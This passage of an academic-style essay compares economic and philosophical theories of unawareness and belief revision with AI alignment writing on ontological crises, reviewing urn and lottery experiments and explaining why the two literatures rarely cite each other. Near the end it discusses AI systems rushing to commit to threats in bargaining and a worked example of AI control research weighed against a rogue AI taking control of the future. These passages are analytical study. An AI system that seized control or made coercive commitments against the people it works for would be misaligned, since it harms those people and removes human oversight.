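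Neither the rules for belief nor those for values give any guidance here, but the agent has other ways to rebuild its beliefs. Dietrich's third rule still requires it to assign probability 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads, and it can check its new physics against thermometer readings. For values, however, no outcome has a utility fixed in every context, and neither a thermometer reading nor a natural latent can show whether the quantum counterpart of a warm room is what the agent ought to want.

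If none of its old outcomes survived, de Blanc's agent would therefore obey the affine rule and the reflection principles whether it still wanted a warm room after learning quantum physics or decided to want a cold one. An argument that it should keep its goal has to rest on something other than these conditions, such as a translation between its two models or its programmers' reasons for choosing the goal.

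The table sets each result about beliefs beside its counterpart for values.

| Beliefs | Values | Does the rule hold for values? | Does its justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability ratios stay the same | Old ratios of utility differences stay the same | Only if one settles beforehand what the old outcomes were; it then covers few discoveries | Partly: the discovery can itself be a reason to change |
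| Awareness Reflection | Preference Awareness Reflection | Only while fundamental values stay the same | No Dutch book, only the cost of binding oneself |
| Credences should be close to the truth | Utilities should be close to true or ideal values | Only if there are such values | Yes for moral realists, perhaps for idealized preferences, no for subjectivists |
| No probability for a new state | No utility for a new outcome | The gap is the same | Evidence can suggest a credence, but there is less to suggest a utility |
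| No guidance if no old event survives | No guidance if no old outcome survives | The gap is the same | Evidence can rebuild credences but not goals |

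## Experiments on beliefs and preferences after surprises

Economists have also tested reverse Bayesianism and invariant risk preferences on people. They surprise participants, mostly students, with marbles or prizes that nobody had mentioned, then check whether old probability ratios or attitudes to risk have changed. People follow both rules better than the philosophers' counterexamples might suggest, but the surprises are much milder than in those examples.

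### Adding balls to an urn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, studied whether people keep their old probability ratios after a surprise. In one experiment, described in a 2022 draft, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. A token was worth 5 euro cents. Participants estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn with 15 balls, which all carried the same new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens. They drew a ball from it and then emptied the urn into the first one. Participants then estimated the probabilities again.

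The correct probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 before the surprise, and 0.32, 0.48 and 0.2 after it. The patient who learned about hearing damage had the same credences. Participants didn't know how many balls there were, but they could see that nobody had removed any of the old ones, so the ratio between the old prizes' probabilities should have stayed the same.

Becker and colleagues told some participants that the first urn contained exactly two prizes, and did not warn them about the second urn. They warned the others that new balls might be added. The table gives the size of the average change in the ratio, regardless of direction.

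| Group | Participants | Average change in ratio | Kept exactly the same ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low new prize | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 14.8 |
| No warning, high new prize | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Warning, low new prize | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Warning, high new prize | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 16.4 |

The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an average change of zero than a range of other values. All four Bayes factors favor zero. On average, participants lowered their estimates for each old prize by between 0.08 and 0.14, so they were not just repeating their first answers. But a different test showed a departure from reverse Bayesianism in the group with a warning and a high prize, where 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

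Only 68 of the 343 people in the table kept exactly the same ratio. The rest made changes that were mostly small and roughly canceled out. They could be trying to follow reverse Bayesianism and making mistakes, or they could be estimating the contents of the urn afresh, since the true ratio of the old balls never changed. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Participants' probability estimates did not have to add up to 1, so anyone who suspected there were other prizes could leave some probability unassigned. Before the surprise, hardly anyone did. Even among the 193 people who had been warned, 182 gave estimates that added up to exactly 1. Yet the warned group asked about 25 tokens more for a draw than people without a warning. Becker and colleagues suggest that people felt more hope than fear about the unknown. In Karni and Vierø's model, however, the utility of an unknown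 outcome affects a choice only if the agent assigns that outcome some probability. Either the estimates failed to capture a vague expectation of something better, or the prices overstated how much people valued a draw. Becker and colleagues mention earlier findings that people ask high selling prices for very uncertain prospects.

### Drawing marbles of unknown colors

In another experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick drew marbles from four virtual urns, 30 from each, without knowing which colors the urns contained. After each draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each color they had seen and how many of any other color. Becker and colleagues had planned for 300 participants but fell short because of the pandemic.

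None of the nine comparisons of ratios just before and just after a new color appeared showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests, although two of the nine Bayes factors were too low to be strong evidence of no change. Across all nine comparisons, the ratio stayed exactly the same in 498 of 1,169 cases. In 320 of those, the participant had not changed any estimates. Some participants may just have pressed a button in the software that filled in the previous estimate.

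But leaving the old estimates alone can be reasonable. Someone who has set aside 20 marbles for other colors can assign some of them to a new color without changing her other estimates, just as the tenant could have drawn her credence in a sale from a catch-all. In a 2023 presentation, however, Becker and colleagues reported that once people had separated the new color from the remaining unknown ones, they gave the two together more marbles, on average, than they had set aside before. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward possibilities listed separately, like that of Ahn and Ergin's insurance customer. Some increase is sensible, though, because drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles.

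### When the urn itself may have changed

A participant whose ratios stay the same may be a reverse Bayesian or may not be paying much attention. To distinguish the two, Becker and colleagues ran a follow-up with 241 participants. Becker (2023) registered the design in advance in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*. Each participant drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, knowing that the mix of colors might change after 30 draws from the first urn, 20 from the second and 10 from the third. The researchers told 121 of the participants that any new mix would have five equally common colors.

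Suppose one of these 121 people has seen twice as many blue marbles as green ones. If she becomes convinced that the mix has changed, she should consider blue and green equally likely instead of keeping the old ratio of 2 to 1.

Becker and colleagues found that when such a change was possible, people eventually replaced their model of the urn with a completely different one. When something new was added to the old contents, people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism. This makes inattention a less convincing explanation of the earlier results. It also fits Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version of the rule, because a new mix is relevant to comparing the old colors.

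The change was much less drastic, however, than a replacement of concepts. There were still blue and green marbles, and participants knew beforehand that the mix might change. They could have given that possibility some credence from the start and conditionalized as they drew more marbles.

### Hidden prizes and attitudes to risk

Ma and Schipper tested whether preferences stay fixed. In May 2015, 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, each made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, in three phases of 16. The sure payments ranged from $9.00 to $16.50. The first and third phases used the same lottery, with prizes of $0, $4, $13, $14 and $21 and an average payout of $13.39. Participants knew every prize and its probability, so if someone's choices changed between those phases, their attitude to risk had probably changed.

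In the second phase, Ma and Schipper used a different lottery and varied what they disclosed about it. The control group saw everything. Participants in the unawareness treatment saw prizes of $14, $20 and $25, but the lottery could also pay $0 or $8. Based on the visible prizes, its average payout was $17.32, more than any of the sure payments, but its true average was $13. The first time a participant chose the lottery, they had about a one in three chance of drawing a hidden prize. If they drew one, a red message beginning "Surprise!" appeared.

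Ma and Schipper gave participants only relative likelihoods, for example that $14 was 12 times as likely as $25. Probabilities for the visible prizes would not have added up to 1, which would have revealed that other prizes were hidden. In two other treatments, participants knew from question marks that some prizes were hidden, and in one of these they could also tell how many. In the ambiguity treatment, participants saw all five prizes but were not told how likely $0 and $8 were.

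Ma and Schipper estimated each person's certainty equivalent, the sure payment she considered as good as the lottery. The table compares each treatment with the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

| Treatment | Participants | Difference in the third phase | Difference in the change between the first and third phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 82 | 0.04 (0.26) | −0.06 (0.22) |
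| Known number of hidden prizes | 81 | −0.32 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.27) |
| Unknown number of hidden prizes | 86 | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.09 (0.22) |
| Ambiguity | 80 | 0.18 (0.24) | −0.30 (0.20) |

Every difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error, and would need to be about twice its standard error to be significant. The unit is unclear, because the average certainty equivalents that Ma and Schipper quote in dollars are lower than the lowest sure payment. If the unit is dollars, the third-phase result for unawareness is compatible with an effect of about 50 cents in either direction.

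Many participants also switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payment as the payment rose, which makes their certainty equivalents unreliable. Among the 138 who were consistent in both phases, the ambiguity treatment did have a significant effect of −0.49, with a standard error of 0.15. Ma and Schipper leave this effect out of their summary. The result depends on only about 22 people in that treatment, none of whom had discovered new prizes. The unawareness treatment had no significant effect among the 138 either.

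Schipper had often assumed stable risk preferences in his own theories but did not expect the assumption to hold in an experiment. He and Ma call their test weak because finding no change in preferences for a single lottery does little to support the assumption, though a change would have been strong evidence against it.

### An experiment that found a change

Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, had already found such a change in an experiment with 508 participants at Maastricht University. Participants first made 16 choices between sure payments and a lottery with seven outcomes, including a Twix chocolate bar, a loss of 1 euro and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 20 euros. One group saw all the outcomes and their probabilities, and another saw only the outcomes. A third group, the unawareness group, saw no probabilities and initially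 only four of the outcomes, all of them gains. They knew the list might be incomplete. The experimenters revealed the other three outcomes in later rounds, or sooner if someone drew one.

All groups then made 16 choices between sure payments and simpler lotteries, each with two prizes and known probabilities. The unawareness group chose the lottery 8.9 times on average, compared with 9.2 for the group that had seen only the outcomes and 9.6 for the group with full information. The groups differed more in how they responded to the spread of the prizes. Mengel and colleagues estimated how strongly a higher standard deviation discouraged people from choosing a lottery. The coefficient was −0.59 for the unawareness group, −0.48 for the outcomes-only group and −0.32 for the full-information group.

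The effect lasted until the end of the experiment. It also appeared in another group, for whom the hidden outcome was a gain of 20 euros rather than a loss of 20 euros, so it did not depend on the loss. Making the first lottery riskier while still disclosing everything had no detectable effect.

Still, the experiment provides only limited evidence that discovering outcomes changes preferences. More than half of the effect also appeared in the group that lacked probabilities but knew every outcome from the start. The remaining difference between that group and the unawareness group fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). All the groups had seen the same seven outcomes by the time they faced the simpler lotteries, so any real difference in their attitudes to risk came from how they had learned about those outcomes or the probabilities.

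Ma and Schipper suspect that some of Mengel and colleagues' participants continued to expect hidden outcomes. These participants had just dealt with a seven-outcome lottery, so one with two outcomes might have looked incomplete. Their beliefs would then have made them cautious, even if their attitudes to risk had not changed. Ma and Schipper avoided this problem in their own experiment by using five prizes in every phase. But Mengel and colleagues had explicitly told participants that the later lotteries had no other outcomes. General suspicion also doesn't explain why the unawareness group chose low-spread lotteries more often than the fully informed group did.

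That reversal may help explain why the two experiments disagree. In Maastricht, the groups behaved almost alike when a lottery's standard deviation was about 4 euros, and differed more when it was much lower or higher. Ma and Schipper tested only one lottery, with a standard deviation of about 5 dollars, so they could have missed a similar effect. The stakes were different, however, so the 4-euro figure can't be applied directly to their experiment. Unlike the Maastricht experiment, Ma and Schipper's involved no losses and measured each person's choices both before and after the surprise. Only the Maastricht unawareness group knew that outcomes might be missing.

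### What small sums of money cannot test

Ma and Schipper's hidden prizes were $0 and $8. Participants hadn't realized that this lottery could pay those amounts, but they had already seen a $0 prize in the first phase and knew what $8 was, so they had no new kind of outcome to evaluate. Becker and colleagues' participants were also familiar with tokens and colors. But the patient who had never thought of hearing damage had to decide how bad it would be, and the Twix is the nearest thing to this in the experiments.

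The surprises also gave participants no reason to doubt the value of the old outcomes. A surprise might make someone more cautious about a gamble for $21, but she still knows what $21 is and why she wanted it. The experiments on preferences therefore test whether attitudes to risk are stable when every outcome keeps its meaning, not whether someone keeps a goal after replacing the model of the world that defined it.

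Larger shocks outside the laboratory may affect people more. Ma and Schipper cite studies in which people became more averse to risk after exposure to war or violence. But Mengel and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from such studies whether people's preferences changed or whether they learned that the world is more dangerous than they had thought.

A better experiment would give participants a goal stated in terms that later turn out to be wrong. For example, they could look after a simulated pond and try to keep its red plants alive. The experimenters would tell half the participants that the red plants matter because they produce oxygen for the fish, and give the other half no reason. Later, a microscope would reveal that the pond contains no plants, only loose clusters of cells that constantly join and separate. One type of cell makes clusters red and spreads the way the red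 plants seemed to, while another type produces the oxygen.

Participants would then decide how much of their fee to give up to protect each type of cell. The experimenters would have asked the same question about the red plants before the discovery. They would also pay for accurate predictions about the pond, to check who had understood the new model. If two people made the same predictions but protected different cells, different factual beliefs about the pond would be unlikely to explain their choices. For comparison, another group would discover only a third kind of plant, an ordinary expansion.

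De Blanc's method would favor the cells that behave most like the red plants, whatever reason participants had heard. If people go back to the reason for a goal, those who had heard about the fish should protect the cells that produce oxygen. Others might decide that nothing in the pond is still worth paying for. The experimenters could not pay people for protecting the right cells, because the payment rule would determine what the goal meant. But without that payment, participants might not care enough about a simulated pond for their choices to reveal much about their goals outside the laboratory.

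## Why the two literatures have stayed apart

An experiment like the one with the simulated pond would combine economists' methods of measuring preferences with alignment writers' examples of goals defined in terms that turn out to be wrong. The two groups have rarely used each other's work. This may be partly because most theorists of unawareness study beliefs, while most writers on ontological crises study goals. But there is also little sign that writers on ontological crises have used the work of economists and philosophers who study how values change.

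### What each side cites

De Blanc's 2011 paper cites only one work, an introduction to AIXI by Marcus Hutter. Karni and Vierø's paper on reverse Bayesianism did not appear in a journal until 2013, but economists had been writing about unawareness since the 1990s, so there was earlier work to cite. Because the paper has only one reference, the omission is little evidence of what de Blanc had read.

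The reference lists on the other side are longer, but Dietrich cites no work on AI alignment, and neither do Steele and Stefánsson in their book. The omission is more surprising in London and Mohseni's paper, because they write about artificial as well as human agents and about refining values as well as beliefs. They call Bradley's book and Steele and Stefánsson's the closest work to their own. They don't cite de Blanc or Dai on ontological crises, or Demski, who had used the same Jeffrey-Bolker theory to criticize the usual idea of a utility function.

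Schipper keeps an online list of research in the field, *The Unawareness Bibliography*. Its February 2025 version has more than 200 entries, but de Blanc's paper is not among them. The list is broad, with papers on quantum games, a hospital's wireless system, and divorce and flirting. But Schipper invites authors to email him if they want their work included, so de Blanc's paper may be missing only because nobody sent it in.

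Alignment writing is harder to check for citations because it often appears in blog posts, which link to other work in passing instead of listing references. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), which does have a reference list, cites de Blanc, three works by the epistemologist William Alston, and an article on decision theory and folk psychology. So at least some people who knew about ontological crises also read academic philosophy.

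A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that connects the two topics. This is weak evidence that none exists. Economists have also called unawareness "unforeseen contingencies", so such a paper might not use the expected words. Much of the writing on ontological crises is also on forums that an arXiv search does not cover.

Researchers who study unawareness also do not always cite each other's work, even on similar problems. Steele and Stefánsson's book does not cite Dietrich, who three years earlier had published a theory of how utilities should change with awareness. Dietrich does not cite the best-known economic model of unforeseen changes in taste, although he cites an earlier paper by the same three economists. This makes it less surprising that economists and alignment writers overlook each other.

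### How much the difference in focus explains

Dietrich complains of the literature's "almost exclusive focus on state unawareness" and hopes to raise awareness of outcome unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson leave the analysis of an agent's ends to others. They explain at the end of their book that they expected new outcomes and new options to work like new states, since all three are propositions in their model. They call this a suitable starting point that deserves further examination. Schipper's 2025 survey of the debate over reverse Bayesianism covers both economists and philosophers, but the debate is only about probabilities.

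These remarks only partly support the explanation from focus, because Dietrich contrasts states with outcomes rather than beliefs with values. Someone can study new outcomes and still let only beliefs change, as Karni and Vierø did. A new state can also bring a new outcome, as the possible sale of the tenant's apartment did.

Some theorists did study values directly. Dietrich gave a rule for revising utilities, and in 2022 Steele and Stefánsson extended their reflection principle to the values of outcomes. Economists had started much earlier, in 1979, when David Kreps modeled people who are unsure what they will want. In 1992 he reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini developed it further in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001).

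### Unforeseen contingencies as future tastes

Kreps's central example is someone who must choose a menu now for a dinner several months away, when she will choose one dish from it. If she already knew that she would want fish, a menu with only fish would be as good as one with fish and steak. If she prefers the longer menu to either dish alone, she must think that she might want either one. Her desire for flexibility reveals her uncertainty, much as a person's choices among bets reveal her credences in Savage's theory.

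Kreps showed that, under fairly weak axioms, such a person acts as if she had a list S of possible future tastes and valued a menu x by the formula

The value of a menu x is V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), where the sum is over all tastes s in S and b is the best dish on the menu for each taste.

The model replaces the unknown events that might change her tastes with the different ways she might end up ranking the dishes, so she doesn't need a list of those events. She might move to the coast, or something might happen that she cannot now imagine.

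In Kreps's model, different lists of future tastes can explain the same choices, a weakness that Dekel and colleagues set out to repair. Suppose there are three dishes, and an agent always prefers a menu with more of them to one with fewer. Either list in the table explains this preference (the numbers are illustrative).

| Possible taste | Fish | Steak | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, taste 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
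| List A, taste 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| List A, taste 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| List B, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| List B, taste 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| List B, taste 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 with list A, and 3, 5 and 6 with list B. Both lists rank the menus in the same order, so we cannot tell from her choices whether she expects to have a second-favorite dish.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and curry, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and curry. With list A, the addition is worthless, because none of the three tastes makes it better than the old menu. With list B, someone with the third taste gets 1.5 from the new toss instead of 1 from the old menu. An observer can therefore tell the two lists apart by asking whether she cares about the addition. Dekel and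 colleagues prove that only one list of future tastes fits her choices if each taste obeys expected utility theory. They also allow for someone who prefers a shorter menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the desserts. In a correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) strengthened two of the axioms because the original versions were too weak.

This is a theory of changing values only in a loose sense. The model treats her the same way whether she might expect to prefer fish because her tastes will have changed or because she will have learned that the steak is bad. It also cannot separate how likely a future taste is from how strong it is, because doubling all the utilities in one row of the table affects her choice of menu in the same way as making that taste twice as likely.

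Dekel and colleagues do not say whether the agent foresees her possible tastes. If she does, they admit, one could argue that nothing important is unforeseen. If she doesn't, the list of tastes is only part of the economist's description of her choices. They cite a related point about contracts by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, that if everyone knows all the possible payoffs, it does not matter that nobody can describe the physical events that would produce them.

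If the difference in focus were the main reason for the separation, alignment writers who wanted a theory of changing goals should have used Kreps, or at least Dietrich. De Blanc did not cite Kreps or Dekel and colleagues, although both papers were available in 2011. This counts slightly against the explanation from focus, but one short paper shows little about what alignment writers in general have read. Checking the links in many posts about ontological crises would be a better test.

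### Other explanations

The two literatures also differ in their aims, the kinds of change they study, and where their authors trained and publish. Each difference could explain the separation, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Focus: beliefs or goals | Alignment writers use economic models of changing values |
| Aims: inferring utilities or specifying them | They ignore models that begin with an agent's choices, even models of changing values |
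| Kind of change: adding possibilities or replacing concepts | They use unawareness theory where an agent adds possibilities, but not where its old concepts disappear |
| Venues and training | Authors working on the same problem overlook each other, and ideas spread where people meet |

Economists usually infer an agent's utilities from her choices. De Blanc's programmer cannot do this, because the agent cannot choose between its options until someone has told it how to value them.

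This would explain why Kreps's work was of little use to de Blanc, even though Kreps's model needs only a fixed set of actions and de Blanc's agent has the same actions before and after it changes its model of the world. Suppose that, before learning quantum physics, the agent preferred having the choice of turning the heater on or off to being stuck with one setting. Using Kreps's formula, we could infer that the agent expected it might want either setting, but the programmer could not work out which one it ought to want afterward.

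The difference in aims does not explain why alignment writers have neglected Dietrich. He also derives utilities from preferences, but his axioms are meant to describe how a rational agent should revise them. Steele and Stefánsson's advice to defer to a more aware self is a similar norm. A programmer could build either rule into a machine. And some writers on ontological crises, such as Dai, want to know what people should value and are not specifying goals for machines.

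The kind of change matters more here. The rules for values in Dietrich and in Steele and Stefánsson need old outcomes that survive the change, so they offer little help with an agent that no longer believes in atoms.

But in some examples of an ontological crisis, the agent keeps some of its old concepts. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has to divide "carbon" into isotopes, which looks like a refinement, and de Blanc's agent finds one more location in a corridor. If de Blanc's agent knew which location was new, under Dietrich's rule it would keep its old utilities for the other four, apart from a change of scale. The rule cannot identify the new location, but de Blanc could have compared his method with it. The kind of change therefore explains why unawareness theory could not have solved the hardest cases, but it does not explain why nobody applied the theory to the easy ones.

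Differences in training and publication venues could explain the separation. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Dai published mainly on websites that few economists read. Dietrich's paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Researchers on either side could easily have gone years without seeing the other side's work.

AI researchers had been studying unawareness for more than 20 years when de Blanc wrote, so the division was not simply between economics and computer science. Fagin and Halpern's founding paper on awareness appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Halpern later worked with Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena on decision processes in which an agent is unaware of some of its possible actions, and they applied the idea to robots. Schipper's bibliography lists several such papers. The groups that overlooked each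 other's work were much smaller than whole disciplines. The missing citations between Dietrich's work and Steele and Stefánsson's suggest that researchers can miss relevant work even when they share a subject and a set of journals.

### Where ideas have crossed

Steele and Stefánsson had more contact with people who think about AI than you would guess from their bibliography. In 2020 they presented work related to their book to a reading group at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. The Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University helped fund Steele's research, and participants in its seminar commented on their 2022 paper about transformative experience.

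This makes it harder to argue that the two sides had no chance to meet, but it does not show that anyone at these meetings mentioned ontological crises. The Oxford institute was not an alignment laboratory, and a project on machine intelligence can fund work on decisions in general. Such contact would make it easier to exchange ideas, but someone would still need a reason to connect a problem about a robot's goals with one about an unaware decision-maker.

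Ideas did spread from unawareness theory to longtermism, a specialty of the Oxford institute. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important, and those effects include many that nobody has thought of. Roussos raised this difficulty in a 2021 talk. Hilary Greaves, whom Steele and Stefánsson thank in their book, and William MacAskill discussed it in a 2025 defense of longtermism. They suggest grouping the unknown possibilities into a catch-all with its own probability and utility, as unawareness theorists had done.

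Alignment writers have also studied awareness growth, but as a question about revising beliefs. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers AI systems that commit to a plan too early. An updateless agent keeps to the plan that looked best from its original point of view, even after it learns more. This can help it make credible threats and promises, so competing AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do. But an agent that rushes may not have thought of everything that matters.

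Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of a resource. The first system thinks the other will accept any offer, so it commits to demanding 80 units instead of an even split. It then realizes that the other system may have made the same commitment, which had not occurred to it. If both insist on 80, they will fight, and each will end up with −20. If the first system is flexible, it will get 50 against a flexible rival and 20 against a committed one.

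| First system's plan | Other system flexible (credence 0.5) | Other system committed (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 80 | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| Be flexible | 50 | 20 | 35 |

An ordinary updateless agent would still demand 80, because its original prior did not include a committed rival. Macé and colleagues propose that the agent should instead revise its prior to include the new possibility, then ask which plan it would have chosen with that revised prior. In this case, it would give up its commitment, even though it wants each share of the resource exactly as much as before.

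This is the only post from the Alignment Forum in Schipper's bibliography. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), which concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), applied the idea to alignment the following year. Demski has therefore written about what happens to a prior when an agent thinks of something new and, earlier, about how an agent can have goals without a complete description of the world. This is to be expected if alignment writers use the theory of awareness growth when an agent adds possibilities to a list it can otherwise keep. It is hard to explain if they are interested only in goals or never encounter the theory.

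DiGiovanni's 2025 work fits the same pattern. DiGiovanni asks whether people who want to do the most good impartially can compare their options when they are unaware of most of the consequences. The method begins with every possibility one can think of, plus a catch-all for the rest. Each possibility is coarse, so one imagines more detailed versions of it and assigns a value to each. The evidence does not determine how likely the versions are, so DiGiovanni uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

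One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. Suppose this research lowers the probability that a rogue AI permanently takes control of the future by 0.02. It raises the probability that benevolent humans do so by 0.01 and that malevolent humans do so by 0.001. The remaining 0.009 goes to other futures, which have a value of 0. If a rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, a benevolent human one 2 and a malevolent human one −0.2, the research changes the expected value of the future by

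−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = 0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, and the research does more harm than good. DiGiovanni considers both figures plausible and thinks it would be arbitrary to average them. Under these assumptions, one should suspend judgment about whether the research is better than nothing from an impartial point of view. One reader objected to such wide ranges, replying that some of the possible harms seem far-fetched and that failing to think of better examples after a serious effort is evidence against them.

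DiGiovanni holds the underlying value function fixed even though the value of "benevolent humans take control" changes from 2 to 0.2. That possibility covers many worlds, some much better than others, and the two figures reflect different views about which of those worlds are likely. An impartial altruist can be unsure which worlds are likely while being certain how good each would be. DiGiovanni can therefore treat the uncertain value of a coarse possibility as a problem about probabilities, as Dietrich's classical agent does when she averages the ways of being rich. De Blanc's agent cannot do this, because its utility function does not apply to the worlds described by its new physics.
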